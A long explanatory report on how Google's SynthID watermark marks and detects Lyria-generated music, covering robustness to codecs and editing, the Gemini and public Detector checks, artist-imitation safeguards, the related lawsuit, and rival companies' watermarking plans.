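Özer and colleagues suspect that codecs will eventually be able to remove watermarks. A perfect codec would keep only what people can hear, so it would remove any watermark that changes only what they can't. That seems right for perfect codecs, but current ones still preserve some sound that people can't hear, and a watermark can use it.

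*CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a watermark can survive neural codecs. Chernin and Fetaya add their watermark to finished speech, much as SynthID adds one to finished music, and they included a neural codec in its training. They report F1, which combines the share of marked clips the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best competing watermark scored at most 25.2% after neural codecs, equivalent to finding about one marked clip in seven if false alarms are rare. On a sample of 200 clips, CRAW scored 98% after EnCodec and 84% after TiCodec, although neither codec was used in its training.

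When Chernin and Fetaya trained the watermark on the wider range of edits, the speech initially sounded worse, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.0 to 3.1. They restored the score to 4.0, partly by leaving the mark out of the areas of the spectrogram where it did the most harm, and added an error-correcting code to recover some of the lost robustness. They did not test CRAW on music, which has a wider range of frequencies than speech and many sounds at once.

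It is unknown where SynthID falls between CRAW and the watermarks that failed. Gowal and colleagues tested their image watermark against some models that rebuild pictures, the closest visual equivalent of a neural codec, and made sure it survived the weaker ones. Google DeepMind may have done something similar for audio but has not published a result.

### Lyria parts in a human-made song

Suppose Tom's band keeps only the accordion from Nadia's shanty and records everything else itself. The band first needs software that splits the song into *stems*, separate tracks for the vocals and the instruments. Many of these programs divide the energy in each cell of the spectrogram among the stems, so the accordion stem would probably contain only part of the watermark.

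Yun and colleagues used software to split each song into vocals and accompaniment, convert the vocals to another singer's voice, and mix the two back together. All four detectors in the table still classified at least 93% of files correctly, most likely because the accompaniment had kept its watermark. When the researchers also cut the songs in half, AudioSeal's accuracy fell to 59%, while MusicMark's stayed at 99%. They did not report results for the vocals or accompaniment alone.

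When the band adds drums, bass and singing, those sounds act as noise and make the mark harder to detect. In the toy scheme, if the accordion kept its full mark and was one of four equally loud parts, the average score would halve. Thirty seconds of accordion would still score 5.8 on average, well above the threshold of 3.09. Ten seconds would average 3.3, and the detector would catch about 59% of such clips.

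A short stretch of Lyria music is easier to detect when it is scored separately from the rest of the song. If a three-minute song contained ten seconds of pure Lyria music, a toy detector that scored the whole song at once would get an average of only 1.6. Scoring those ten seconds separately would give 6.6. Google DeepMind's 2024 description of SynthID says it can look for the mark at different points in a track, which is useful in such cases.

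Once the accordion's watermark is found, someone still has to decide how to describe the song. For images and video, Google says a positive result means its AI created or edited all or part of the file. If the same applies to audio, a song the band wrote and sang around one Lyria accordion line could get the same result as a song Gemini made from a single prompt. Gowal and colleagues list handling partial watermarks as future work. Researchers who build AI-music classifiers have a similar problem with mixed songs, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes a move towards estimating how much of a track is AI-generated.

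### Deliberate removal and forgery

People who set out to remove watermarks have succeeded against several published audio watermarks, as Li and colleagues report.

An attacker might also add a mark where it doesn't belong. If a rival copied SynthID's mark onto a singer's own recording, the singer could be accused of passing off AI music as human work. This could be more damaging than a missing mark, because people have good reason to treat a positive result as strong evidence. *AudioMarkBench* (2024), an early benchmark, already warned of changes that attackers craft to deceive audio watermarking systems.

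Google DeepMind's known defenses come from its work on images. Gowal and colleagues suggest tying each mark to its image, restricting access to the software, and combining the watermark with a fingerprint database. With the database, an image would have to carry the correct message and match something Google's models had generated. If the same approach were used for music, a singer's recording with a copied mark would fail the second check, because Google would have no record of generating the song.

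Such a database costs money to maintain, and accidental matches become more common as it grows. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect operators to keep fingerprints only for a limited time, after which the check could no longer be used to clear anyone. Google has not said whether it stores fingerprints of Lyria songs, and it has published no forgery tests for the audio watermark. A singer who disputed a positive result might have to produce the session files or a copy of the song from before Lyria existed.

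## Checking a song in Gemini and in Google's other tools

Most people with a Google account can check a song for SynthID in the Gemini app. The reply is harder to interpret, because it mixes the result of a watermark test with Gemini's own assessment.

### Running a check in Gemini

Suppose the employee of the streaming service wants to check Tom's upload. She signs in to Gemini with a personal account or a qualifying Workspace account, clicks "Add files" and uploads the song. Then she asks about it in ordinary words, and Google suggests asking whether Google AI created or edited the file, or just "Is this AI-generated?" She can also pick a file from Google Drive, but only if she has connected Workspace to Gemini and left the Keep Activity setting on.

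As of late August 2026, Google set these limits:

- one file per check, of up to 100 MB
- less than an hour of audio per file
- about 10 audio checks in any 24 hours, with up to three hours of audio in total

The EBU (2026) gave the same 100 MB limit in its guide to that summer's new detectors.

For uncompressed music, the size limit matters more than the time limit. CD-quality stereo takes about 10.6 MB a minute, so 100 MB holds about nine and a half minutes. A three-minute song at a high studio setting (24 bits and 96,000 samples per second) takes about 104 MB, just over the limit. An hour-long MP3 at 192 kilobits per second would fit, at 86 MB. Converting an oversized file to FLAC, which compresses sound without loss, is better than converting it to MP3, which might weaken the mark.

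Ten checks a day is enough for an album but far too few to screen a streaming service's uploads. Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, and one account would need more than 24 years to check one day's worth.

Gemini can also check music inside a video, scanning the soundtrack separately from the pictures. In Google's sample reply, Gemini reports SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. Nadia might see the same result if she put part of her shanty under real footage of the dishwasher. The video check arrived in December 2025, about two months before Google announced the check for audio files. The video has to be shorter than 90 seconds. For a longer one, it makes more sense to extract the soundtrack and upload that as audio.

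Gemini also checks for Content Credentials and shows which company signed them. But it reads only credentials that use version 2.2 or later of the standard and come from products on an approved list, and it can't read credentials that an app stores separately from the file, so a song could have credentials that Gemini doesn't show. If Gemini reports that credentials are invalid, someone may have changed the file without updating its history, or the app that wrote the credentials may be unsupported or have had a bug.

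### Gemini's own reasoning

Google did not explain in February, or in its earlier post about the video check, how Gemini combines the watermark result with its own reasoning or what happens if the two conflict.

The watermark detector's result and a chat model's judgment are very different kinds of evidence. The detector checks for one particular signal, and Google can measure how often it is wrong by running it on songs with and without the mark. A chat model writes a plausible answer to a question about a file. The answer may draw on real clues, like slurred consonants or a verse that wanders off, but human singers slur their words too, and those clues should become rarer as music models improve. The answer might also depend on things unrelated to the sound, such as the file name or how the employee phrases her question. If she writes "this is obviously AI, right?", Gemini may be more likely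 to agree.

Analytics Vidhya's *How to Detect AI-Generated Content?* (2025) describes a trial of Gemini's checks that shows the problem. Gemini found no SynthID in one image, so it analyzed the contents and concluded that the image was possibly a painting, which it wasn't. The tester also complained of crashes, and of waits of more than two minutes in Gemini's slower "thinking" mode. This was one person's trial of images in December 2025, and Gemini has had several new models since, so I wouldn't use it to estimate how often Gemini misjudges a song.

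The watermark check can also fail. The EBU reports that it missed a Google AI image after someone photographed the image on a screen. The musical equivalent would be recording the shanty from a loudspeaker.

The employee can separate the watermark result from Gemini's own judgment by asking directly whether it found a SynthID watermark, and where. If Gemini replies that it found no watermark but that the vocals sound synthetic, the first part is a test result, while the second is more like an opinion, and she doesn't know how reliable Gemini's opinions are. The opinion might be a reason to look into the song further, but she shouldn't remove the song because of it.

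### What each result means

Google's help page explains three possible results of the SynthID check. The page also covers audio checks, but these explanations mention only images and videos, so applying them to songs is partly a guess.

According to Google, if Gemini detects SynthID, Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. For video, Gemini also reports which portion contains the mark, though Google warns that the mark may not run throughout that portion. The same caution seems sensible for a song. If Gemini reports a mark between 0:40 and 1:10, the employee can't be sure that Lyria made every sound in those thirty seconds.

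If Gemini finds no mark, Google tells users that its AI did not create or edit the image or video, though another company's AI might have. That claim is too strong, given Google's warning on the same page about heavily altered files. The person who photographed a Google AI image on a screen would have been wrongly told that Google's AI wasn't involved. It would be more accurate to say that Gemini found no mark, which could mean that Google's AI wasn't involved or that the mark is too damaged to find.

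The third possible result is inconclusive. Google says this commonly happens when the content is too simple or abstract to hold a watermark, or when the AI edit is too small. In music, the first reason might apply to a single quiet flute note, which has little sound to hide a watermark under, and the second to a two-second AI drum fill in a song otherwise played by people. The image watermark detector can also abstain when a score is ambiguous, and if the audio detector can too, that may explain some inconclusive results.

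An unclear result shouldn't count as even weak evidence of AI use. The employee would do better to ask Tom for the original file or a longer section and check again.

### An example with 1,000 songs

The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose the employee checks 1,000 songs, which would take her 100 days at ten a day. Lyria generated 20, generators whose marks Gemini can't read made 480, and humans made 500. The detector finds the mark in 95% of the Lyria songs and wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of the other 980.

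She would expect 20 × 0.95 = 19 correct detections and 980 × 0.001 = 0.98 false alarms. The share of positive results that are correct is then

19 ÷ (19 + 0.98) ≈ 95%

This is the chance that a flagged song came from Lyria. The chance that it came from any AI model is slightly higher, about 97.5%, because roughly half of the false alarms would be songs from other AI generators.

The other 980 songs would get a negative result. They would include the one Lyria song that the detector missed and about 479.5 songs from other generators, so the chance that one of them is AI-generated is

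(1 + 479.5) ÷ 980 ≈ 49%

The negative result barely changes the employee's estimate of the chance that AI made the song, which was 50% before the check. It does lower her estimate of the chance that Lyria made it, from 2% to 0.1%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Positive results that are correct | Chance of Lyria after a negative | Chance of any AI after a negative |
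|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Detector finds only 50% of Lyria songs | 91% | 1% | 49.5% |
| False positive rate of 1% | 66% | 0.1% | 49% |
| All 500 AI songs are from Lyria | 99.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Heavy editing might give results like those in the second row. Positive results would still be fairly trustworthy, but a negative result would only halve the chance that the song came from Lyria. In the third row, a third of the positive results would be wrong, for the same reason as in the radio station's archive. The employee would then be accusing people like Tom on rather poor evidence.

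In the last row, a negative result becomes strong evidence that a human made the song, though the detector is no better than before. So in the original example, a negative result is weak evidence mainly because most AI songs never had a mark that Gemini could read. A better detector would hardly help. Google would have to persuade more companies to add marks, and its tools would have to read them.

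In practice, the employee would probably check only songs she already suspected. The chance that a song was AI-generated would then be higher than 50% before the check, but a negative result would still barely reduce it if the suspicious songs came from a similar mix of generators.

### From early testers to Search and Chrome

Google had a tool for checking audio before it added the feature to Gemini. In May 2025, nine months before Lyria 3, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a separate website for checking content made with Google's AI, including earlier versions of Lyria. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waitlist to use it. The site accepted audio from the start and pinpointed the segments that contained a mark. Support for video and text was to follow within weeks.

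Google then brought the check to the Gemini app for everyone else, starting with images. It said in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that video and audio would follow, and it added both over the next few months.

At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google began adding the check to Search and said that Chrome would get it over the following weeks. It is unclear whether either accepts songs. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) explains how people can ask about an image with Lens, AI Mode, Circle to Search or Gemini in Chrome, and Search Engine Journal also described the Search feature as a check for images. But Google DeepMind now tells people to upload an "image, video or audio clip" and says that Gemini, Search and Chrome will look for the mark. Google may have added audio after May, or Google DeepMind may have described the three tools together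 even though they differ slightly. Gemini and the newer public Detector definitely accept audio, so they are the safer choice for checking a song.

In May, Google also announced a detection service for software developers, which would let a company's own programs send files to Google and receive results automatically. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* lists only image formats (JPEG, PNG and WebP) as supported, although automatic checking like this sounds like what a streaming service would need. At that point, the service was in a private preview that companies had to apply for.

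It also works differently from the SynthID check. Google Cloud describes models that analyze pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and other statistical oddities in images from Google's and other companies' AI, which makes it a classifier. Google Cloud warns that it can miss AI-generated images and wrongly flag others, and that customers must not use its output as the only basis for removing content or punishing users. That seems like good advice for songs too, especially if the evidence is Gemini's opinion.

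#### How much audio Google has marked

Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that SynthID had marked 60,000 years of audio and more than 100 billion images and videos. By then, according to Google, people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that by October the totals had risen to 240,000 years of audio and more than 180 billion images and videos, with over a million checks a day across Gemini, Search and Chrome.

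The amount of marked audio quadrupled in less than five months, while the number of marked images and videos nearly doubled. Lyria probably contributed to the growth in audio, but Google didn't separate music from speech, so we can't work out from these figures how many songs people made. If all 60,000 years of audio were 30-second songs, there would be about 63 billion of them.

These numbers show that Google applies the watermark on an enormous scale, but they don't measure the detector's accuracy. People could run a million checks a day even if many of the results were wrong. They also seem to check only a tiny fraction of what Google marks. Fifty million checks is one for every 2,000 marked images and videos, and some of those checks must have been of files with no mark.

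### The public SynthID Detector

On 7 October 2026, Kohli announced that the SynthID Detector was open to everyone. The website is free and in English. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and that a Google representative confirmed there was no other way to access the site.

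The Detector accepts WAV, MP3, OGG, FLAC, AAC and M4A audio files (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", and for audio it shows which segments contain the mark. This makes it a better choice than Gemini for someone who wants only the watermark result, without a chat model's opinion.

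Google explains a negative result more carefully in the Detector's FAQ than on Gemini's help page, saying that a missing watermark does not entirely rule out AI. It also says that in very rare cases the Detector can report a watermark in a file that never had one. Google recommends uploading the best-quality copy available and looking for other evidence before making a decision.

According to Constantin, Google's sample result includes the text "was made or edited with Google AI" and a warning that the file may have changed since. If the Detector names the company for every partner, the employee could tell a Lyria song from one made with another company's tools, even though both use SynthID.

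#### Whose marks each tool can read

The public Detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Google says that Apple will follow soon. Gemini recognizes only Google's marks. OpenAI's own checking page accepts audio and looks for SynthID, but Simons reports that it finds only OpenAI's marks. ElevenLabs is also a SynthID partner but isn't among the companies named for the public Detector. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Gemini, Search and Chrome can't yet detect the mark in ElevenLabs audio, and directs people to the company's own detector.

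| Tool | Accepts a song? | Whose marks it reads |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector for early testers (May 2025) | Yes | Google |
| Gemini app (audio since February 2026) | Yes | Google |
| Search and Chrome (since May 2026) | Unclear | Google |
| Google Cloud's detection service (May 2026) | No, images only | None; it looks for traces of AI |
| OpenAI's checking page | Yes | OpenAI |
| Public SynthID Detector (October 2026) | Yes | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow |

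Trying the public Detector after a negative result in Gemini can therefore help, but how much depends on which generators people use. If 100 of the 480 songs from other generators in the earlier example carried marks that the Detector could read, and it was just as accurate on those, a negative result would lower the chance that a song is AI-generated from 50% to about 44%. That is lower than the 49% from Gemini alone, but still close to even odds. Suno and Udio, two of the best-known music generators, are not on the Detector's list.

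#### Limits on bulk checks and repeated tests

The streaming service can't use the Detector to check songs at scale either, because Google limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software, as Rijo reports. The Cloud service only handles images, so none of these tools can be used to screen thousands of songs automatically, though Google could have private arrangements with particular companies. Musicians with unreleased songs may want to know that Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

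Opening the Detector to the public also has a drawback, because Tom can use it too. He can edit the shanty, upload it, and repeat until the Detector no longer finds the mark. This is a crude version of the attack that led Gowal and colleagues to recommend restricting access to the image detector. Google's daily limits slow him down, and so does showing a simple result instead of a score, which he could use to see whether each change was helping. But these measures protect better against a program that needs thousands of attempts than against a person who needs five. If running the song through a neural codec removes the mark, Tom could find out with one upload.

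## Limits on imitating artists and copying songs

If the shanty had sounded just like a famous folk singer, SynthID would still have marked it as usual, without changing the tune, the words or the voice. The watermark could later help the singer show that the recording wasn't hers, but only if someone checked the file. A filter against copying lets through any track that matches no existing song, and adds nothing to tell listeners that AI made it.

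Google therefore has separate controls on imitation. It checks prompts, takes some precautions in training, compares finished tracks with existing music, accepts reports, and forbids certain uses in its terms. It has described each control briefly and has not published error rates.

### Style, voice, melody and lyrics

Google's rules depend on which part of a song the user wants to copy.

| Part of a song | What it means | Google's published rule |
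|---|---|---|
| Style | Features many songs can share, such as genre, tempo, instruments and mood | May resemble that of an artist named in the prompt |
| Voice | The sound of one person's singing, including its tone and accent | Developers' requests for a particular artist's voice are off limits |
| Melody | The sequence of notes and their rhythm, whoever performs it | No specific rule, but filters compare tracks with "existing content" |
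| Lyrics | The words | Developers' requests for copyrighted lyrics are off limits |

Style, voice and melody overlap. Fans may recognize a singer's style mainly by her hoarse voice, and a short piano riff can be part of both the style and the melody. Google allows a similar style but restricts voices, and it hasn't explained where it draws the line between them.

### What happens to the prompt

Users may name an artist in the Gemini app. Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Gemini uses the name as "broad creative inspiration" and makes a track with "a similar style or mood". In March 2026, Google stated that Lyria 3 and Gemini "do not mimic artists", which is a stronger claim than the launch post made, since that post only described what the model was designed for.

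Developers who use Lyria through Google's API, the interface for outside software, have a different rule. Google tells them that safety filters check every prompt and block those that ask for a particular artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. (The Next Web pointed out how closely this matches the conduct for which a Munich court had held Suno liable five weeks earlier, though Google has not linked the two.)

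The two rules are compatible if Google treats "in the style of" and "in the voice of" as different requests. But Google has not published a list of blocked requests for the app. If Nadia asks for a singer's voice, Gemini might refuse, or it might make something in a similar style without telling her it ignored part of her request.

Google Cloud's *Lyria*, a page for business customers, lists "recitation checking" and "artist intent checks" among the checks. "Recitation" presumably means repeating existing material, such as the words of a known song. "Artist intent" suggests software that assesses what the user is trying to get, which would be more flexible than a list of banned names. Google Cloud does not explain how either check works.

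The rule is stricter at Artlist, a stock music and video company that offers Lyria 3 to its customers. Artlist warns that including the name of an artist or a song will block generation, but doesn't say whether the block is its own or Google's. It suggests that users who want a song in the style of Taylor Swift instead describe a country-pop crossover with acoustic guitar, storytelling lyrics and "bright, airy vocals". This advice shows that a ban on names achieves little by itself, because users can ask for much the same thing without using a name.

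Google may also replace an artist's name in a prompt with a description of the artist's style, although it has not confirmed this. PPC Land reports that Lyria 3.5 uses an internal prompt rewriter whose results users can't see, and the replacement could happen there. PPC Land also notes that this hidden step makes it hard to investigate why a track sounds familiar. The rewriter might have closely described a famous song, or the resemblance might be a coincidence.

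### Four sample prompts

Suppose Nadia is a fan of Orla Finch, an invented singer with a low, hoarse voice, whose biggest hit is "Low Tide Letter". Here is how the controls should apply to four requests she might make.

The app's rule on named artists applies to a prompt such as "A sea shanty about my dishwasher in the style of Orla Finch." Gemini should make a track that may share Finch's slow tempos and use of the harmonium, but not her voice or tunes. The same prompt would fail on Artlist.

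The prompt "A sea shanty about my dishwasher, sung by Orla Finch" asks for a particular voice, so the prompt check should block it, at least for developers. Dream Track showed that Google could build such a feature, but the singers in that experiment, unlike Finch, had consented.

**"Sing the chorus of 'Low Tide Letter' as a sea shanty."** The prompt check should block this too, because the words are copyrighted. The song would be harder to catch if Nadia pasted in the chorus without the title, which she could do because Google lets users supply their own lyrics. The check would have to recognize the text itself, and Google has not said whether it compares pasted lyrics with a database. The check would also have to allow the words of real sea shanties, many of which are old enough to be out of copyright.

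The prompt "a slow waltz with harmonium and a low, hoarse female voice that cracks on the high notes" contains no name for the prompt check to detect. Google encourages requests like this on its product page for the app, which advises users to specify a singer's gender, vocal texture and range, and gives "Raspy Rocker" as an example. If the result has the melody of "Low Tide Letter", the output filter should catch it. If it has only Finch's voice, it may pass every control, because Google has not said that the filter compares voices.

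### Precautions in training

According to the model card, Google DeepMind filtered Lyria 3's training data and used conditional pre-training, which usually means labeling the training examples so that developers can steer the model towards some kinds of output and away from others. It then fine-tuned the model on selected examples and adjusted it using feedback from people and automated critics. Any of these steps could make a model less likely to imitate a singer, but Google DeepMind presents them as general safety measures and doesn't say which, if any, it used for that purpose.

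It also removed duplicates from the data. This probably helps prevent copying, because generative models are more likely to memorize something that appears many times in their training data. It may help least with hit songs, which exist in many versions that aren't exact duplicates, such as live recordings, remixes and covers.

Lyria 3 learned from audio paired with text descriptions. If those descriptions never named the artist, the model would have had little chance to connect a name with a voice, though it could still connect "low, hoarse female voice" with singers who have one. In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), independent musicians suing Google allege that it stripped artists' names and song titles from recordings before training, and they object that this separates the music from its owners. In its motion to dismiss the case, Google (2026) cited the allegation as a reason to doubt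 that it had extracted anyone's individual "voiceprint", but did not confirm that the allegation was true.

Google DeepMind had specialists from outside the development team look for weaknesses in the model, but it has not published what they found or whether they tried to make Lyria imitate anyone. The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* points out that Google discloses neither its specific training data nor its commercial deals, so outsiders can't easily work out which artists the model might be able to imitate.

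### The output filter

Google checks finished tracks "against existing content", a phrase it has used about both the Gemini app and its wider range of products. It has not said what that content is, how similar a track must be to count as a match, or what happens to a track that matches. It also has not said whether the check compares recordings, melodies, lyrics or all of them.

Google could check Lyria's songs against the catalog in Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploads. The catalog holds more than 50 million reference files from rights holders, according to the musicians' lawsuit as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. Google has not said that the Lyria filter uses it. If it does, the filter would not protect songs that nobody has registered with Content ID.

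The size of such a catalog makes the similarity threshold hard to set. Suppose the filter compares each new track with 50 million songs, and the chance that it wrongly finds a match in any one comparison is one in a billion. If the comparisons were independent, the expected number of false matches per track would be

50,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.05

so the filter would wrongly stop about 5% of original tracks. To reduce that to one track in a thousand, the error rate would have to be one in 50 billion comparisons. Google could achieve this by requiring a much closer match, but then more tracks with slightly altered melodies would get through. These numbers are invented, but any filter that searches a large catalog faces this trade-off, especially in popular music, where many songs share chord progressions and short runs of notes.

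How a filter compares songs matters as much as its threshold. Ordinary fingerprints usually miss a new performance of the same tune, so Google would need other software that allows for changes of key to catch copied melodies. For example, a melody that begins E-flat, G-flat, F would begin A, C, B if a user had it moved to A minor. All three notes are different, but the steps between them are still three semitones up and one down, so a filter would have to compare the steps rather than the notes to detect the copy.

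Either kind of filter would ignore most of what people mean by style, which fits Google's rule that tracks may share a style. A filter for voices would need another method and a catalog of singers' voices, and that catalog would raise privacy questions.

### Reports and terms of use

If a track gets past these controls, people can report it to Google, on their own behalf or someone else's. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* mentions a separate form for business customers to report suspected abuse.

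Reporting can only help after someone has noticed a problem. Finch can't report a song that Nadia plays only for Tom. If Tom uploads it to a streaming service, Finch has to hear it and suspect that it came from Lyria, which she can't tell by listening. Even if Google agrees with her, it can't delete the copy Tom downloaded. Google has not explained how it assesses reports of Lyria songs or what it does about the ones it upholds.

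Users also agree to Google's terms of service and its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which ban violating other people's intellectual property and privacy rights. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the policy also prohibits misrepresentation and misleading activities. Tom would probably break that rule if he released the shanty as a lost Orla Finch recording, but the case would be less clear if he used his own band's name.

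These terms give Google grounds to act against a user, but they don't prevent the user from making the track, so their effect depends on enforcement. The musicians suing Google argue that it should be responsible for what users do because it can monitor prompts and outputs and suspend users. Google replies that controlling its own systems doesn't mean it controls other people's infringement. That may be a sound legal argument, but it offers little reassurance to singers who hope Google will enforce its terms.

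### What testers have heard

No one appears to have published a systematic test of whether Lyria imitates artists. The most informative trial so far is by a journalist with a music degree, writing for the South Korean technology site Digital Today.

The journalist wanted a track like Kendrick Lamar's "HUMBLE." and first asked for the song to be broken down into elements that would work in a prompt. The answer, based on open sources such as Wikipedia, described hardcore hip-hop and trap at 150 beats per minute, with a deep electronic bass and a distorted piano. The journalist then asked for a track with these features, but in A minor instead of E-flat minor to avoid copying.

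Lyria 3 produced a trap track built around a distorted grand piano repeating a single low note, and the journalist thought anyone would say it sounded like "HUMBLE." But the rapper did not sound like Lamar. The voice seemed closer to Eminem's, and the rhymes and rhythm were hard to make out. The journalist concluded that Lyria follows the rules of a genre but avoids an artist's signature traits, such as the voice.

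This result fits Google's rule quite well, since the song kept the style but not the voice. It also shows how much of a song a detailed description can recreate. But it was one attempt at one song, by someone who knew what to listen for, and Lyria can give a different result each time. We also can't tell whether the voice differed because of a safeguard or because the description didn't specify Lamar's voice.

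The same journalist uploaded the sheet music for the jazz standard "Misty" and asked for a jazz trio version. Lyria did not refuse, but it returned something like a 1980s Korean pop song, with new lyrics about a name on old paper. The journalist compared it to the singer Yoo Jae-ha's work, though the request hadn't mentioned him. This is weak evidence about the filters, because Lyria may have been unable to read the melody.

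By contrast, Powell (2026) wrote in *Who Is AI Music For?* that asking Lyria 3 Pro for ska punk produces a competent but generic song, and that Gemini won't produce one that sounds like a particular band, such as Mustard Plug. He meant this mainly as a criticism, since he doubts that anyone will come to love such songs, but the behavior he describes is roughly what Google promised.

The two accounts may differ because one prompt was more specific than the other. "Ska punk" fits far more songs than a list of the tempo, bass and piano sound of "HUMBLE." does. If so, the risk of a close imitation depends less on whether a prompt names an artist than on how specific it is, and Google's published prompt rules do little about specific descriptions.

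A better test would cover many artists, both famous and obscure. For each one, researchers would generate songs from prompts that name the artist, prompts that describe the artist without the name, and, for comparison, prompts that give only a genre. Listeners who hadn't seen the prompts would then say whom, if anyone, each song resembled. The test would need many songs, because a small sample can easily miss occasional imitation. If 20 songs showed no imitation, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 300 songs, that limit would fall to 1%.

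### The dispute over imitation

Google argues that imitating a sound does not infringe the copyright in a recording. US law protects a recording's actual sounds from being copied, but it allows new recordings that imitate them. In its motion to dismiss, Google cites this rule and a 2025 decision in which a court applied it to AI imitations of voices. There is also a reasonable case for the rule apart from the law, because musicians learn by imitating each other. If Finch could own the combination of harmonium and slow waltzes, she would probably owe something to the singers she took it from.

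The rule concerns only recordings. Melodies and lyrics have their own copyright, so a new recording of Finch's tune could still infringe. Other laws can also give a voice some protection. In 1988, a US appeals court revived Bette Midler's lawsuit over a Ford commercial in which another singer imitated her.

The musicians who sued Google in March 2026 argue that AI music can harm them even if it copies no recording. Their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, point to the fees that artists earn when advertisers, podcasters and game makers license their songs. These buyers often choose music by mood, genre, tempo and length, which Lyria users also specify, and 30 seconds is long enough for many of these uses. If an advertiser who wants something like Finch's music describes her sound to Gemini instead of paying her, she loses the fee even if the track contains none of her notes.

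Part of that loss would occur even without imitation, because a cheap generic waltz might also satisfy the advertiser. The objection is stronger when naming Finch gets the user a better substitute. The musicians complain that Google's systems accept artists' names and use them to shape the results, and that listeners can't hear the watermark on the finished track. Someone who hears the advertisement may therefore assume that Finch performed in it or approved it. Refusing all names, as Artlist does, would address part of this complaint, but not the part about descriptions that don't name the artist.

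Among other claims, the musicians allege false endorsement and say Google misleads people by stating that Lyria 3 is not designed to mimic artists and that its filters check for conflicts with existing rights. Google mainly responds that the musicians have not identified any infringing track or any listener who mistook a Lyria song for their work, as Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* also reports.

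This is a real weakness in their case, but it is little evidence of how well the filters work. The musicians sued 16 days after Lyria 3 launched, and their complaint is mostly about training. They are also not very famous, so a model may be less likely to produce a recognizable imitation of them than of a star.

The musicians treat Google's admission that its approach "might not be foolproof" as evidence that Google knew Lyria might infringe. Google replies that general awareness of a risk does not prove intent, and that its filters suggest the opposite. Intent matters because, under a March 2026 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that use. A filter can therefore help Google in court even if it misses many copies.

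Google also argues that a singer must be well known before an imitation of her voice can count as a false endorsement, because otherwise listeners would not connect the voice with her. That makes sense for a claim about confusion, but it would protect stars more than little-known musicians, who may be hurt more by losing a few licensing fees. The court does not appear to have ruled on Google's motion as of early December 2026.

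## What Suno, Udio, ElevenLabs and Stability AI do

Nadia could have made her shanty with another company's music generator. Suno and Udio turn a short description into a finished song, much as Lyria does. ElevenLabs, which is better known for synthetic speech, sells a generator called Eleven Music, and Stability AI makes the Stable Audio models. If Nadia had used one of these, the streaming service's employee would depend on whether that company hides a watermark in the sound, lets outsiders check for it, and shares fingerprints of its songs, as well as on how freely it lets users download songs and what it does when a prompt names an artist.

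### Watermarks

In March 2024, almost two years before Lyria 3 reached Gemini, Suno said in *Introducing v3* that it had developed "proprietary, inaudible watermarking technology" that could detect whether a song came from Suno (dated by The Decoder's *Suno AI claims its new AI model can generate "radio-quality music"*, 2024). The announcement didn't include error rates or a list of edits that the watermark should survive.

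On 6 August 2026, Suno's chief executive wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) that Suno would adopt "new audio watermarking and fingerprinting technology" in the coming weeks. He described the tools as durable and hard to tamper with, but didn't mention the watermark from 2024. Suno may have stopped using that watermark, found it too fragile, or kept its detector for internal use. The last explanation would fit the new technology's stated purpose, which is to help Suno work with distribution platforms against fraud.

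Suno's new terms of service give the best hint of what the new mark might contain. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, Suno reserves the right to add a fingerprint, watermark or metadata showing which subscription tier a song came from and whether the user got it through a permitted download. To show this, a watermark would have to encode a message as well as be detectable. Three tiers and two kinds of copy make six combinations, which fit in three bits. The toy scheme from earlier could spread each bit over ten seconds of a thirty-second song and would almost never misread one.

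Users can play songs on Suno's site without downloading them, and someone could record the playback. If Suno marked only downloads, that recording would have no mark, so Suno would have to mark the streamed version as well to recognize the recording as an unauthorized copy.

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) lists upload screening and greater transparency among the safeguards already in place, but names no watermark or fingerprint. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), published the same day, reports only that the company has committed to both. Suno doesn't appear to have announced the launch of either since. As of early December 2026, it has claimed to have one watermark and promised another, and there is no public tool for detecting either.

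ElevenLabs began adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark in June 2026, starting with speech made by free users. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the watermark was due to reach all subscription tiers and all audio products, including music, in July, but ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have confirmed that it did.

It is also slightly unclear whether the mark is still SynthID. The answer in ElevenLabs' help center mentions "SynthID watermarking", while another copy on the company's main website mentions only "watermarking". ElevenLabs might have changed its technology, or might want the freedom to, or somebody might have simplified the text. Neither copy has a date and both give the same July schedule, so the different wording is weak evidence of a switch. Google has also named ElevenLabs as a SynthID partner. ElevenLabs most likely still uses SynthID, but its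 help pages don't confirm this for music.

ElevenLabs added no watermark to anything made before June 2026. It also offers other companies' models on its platform, and tells users that audio from those models generally doesn't carry its SynthID mark. So the company's own detector might not find a mark in a song made on the ElevenLabs website.

### What each public checker looks for

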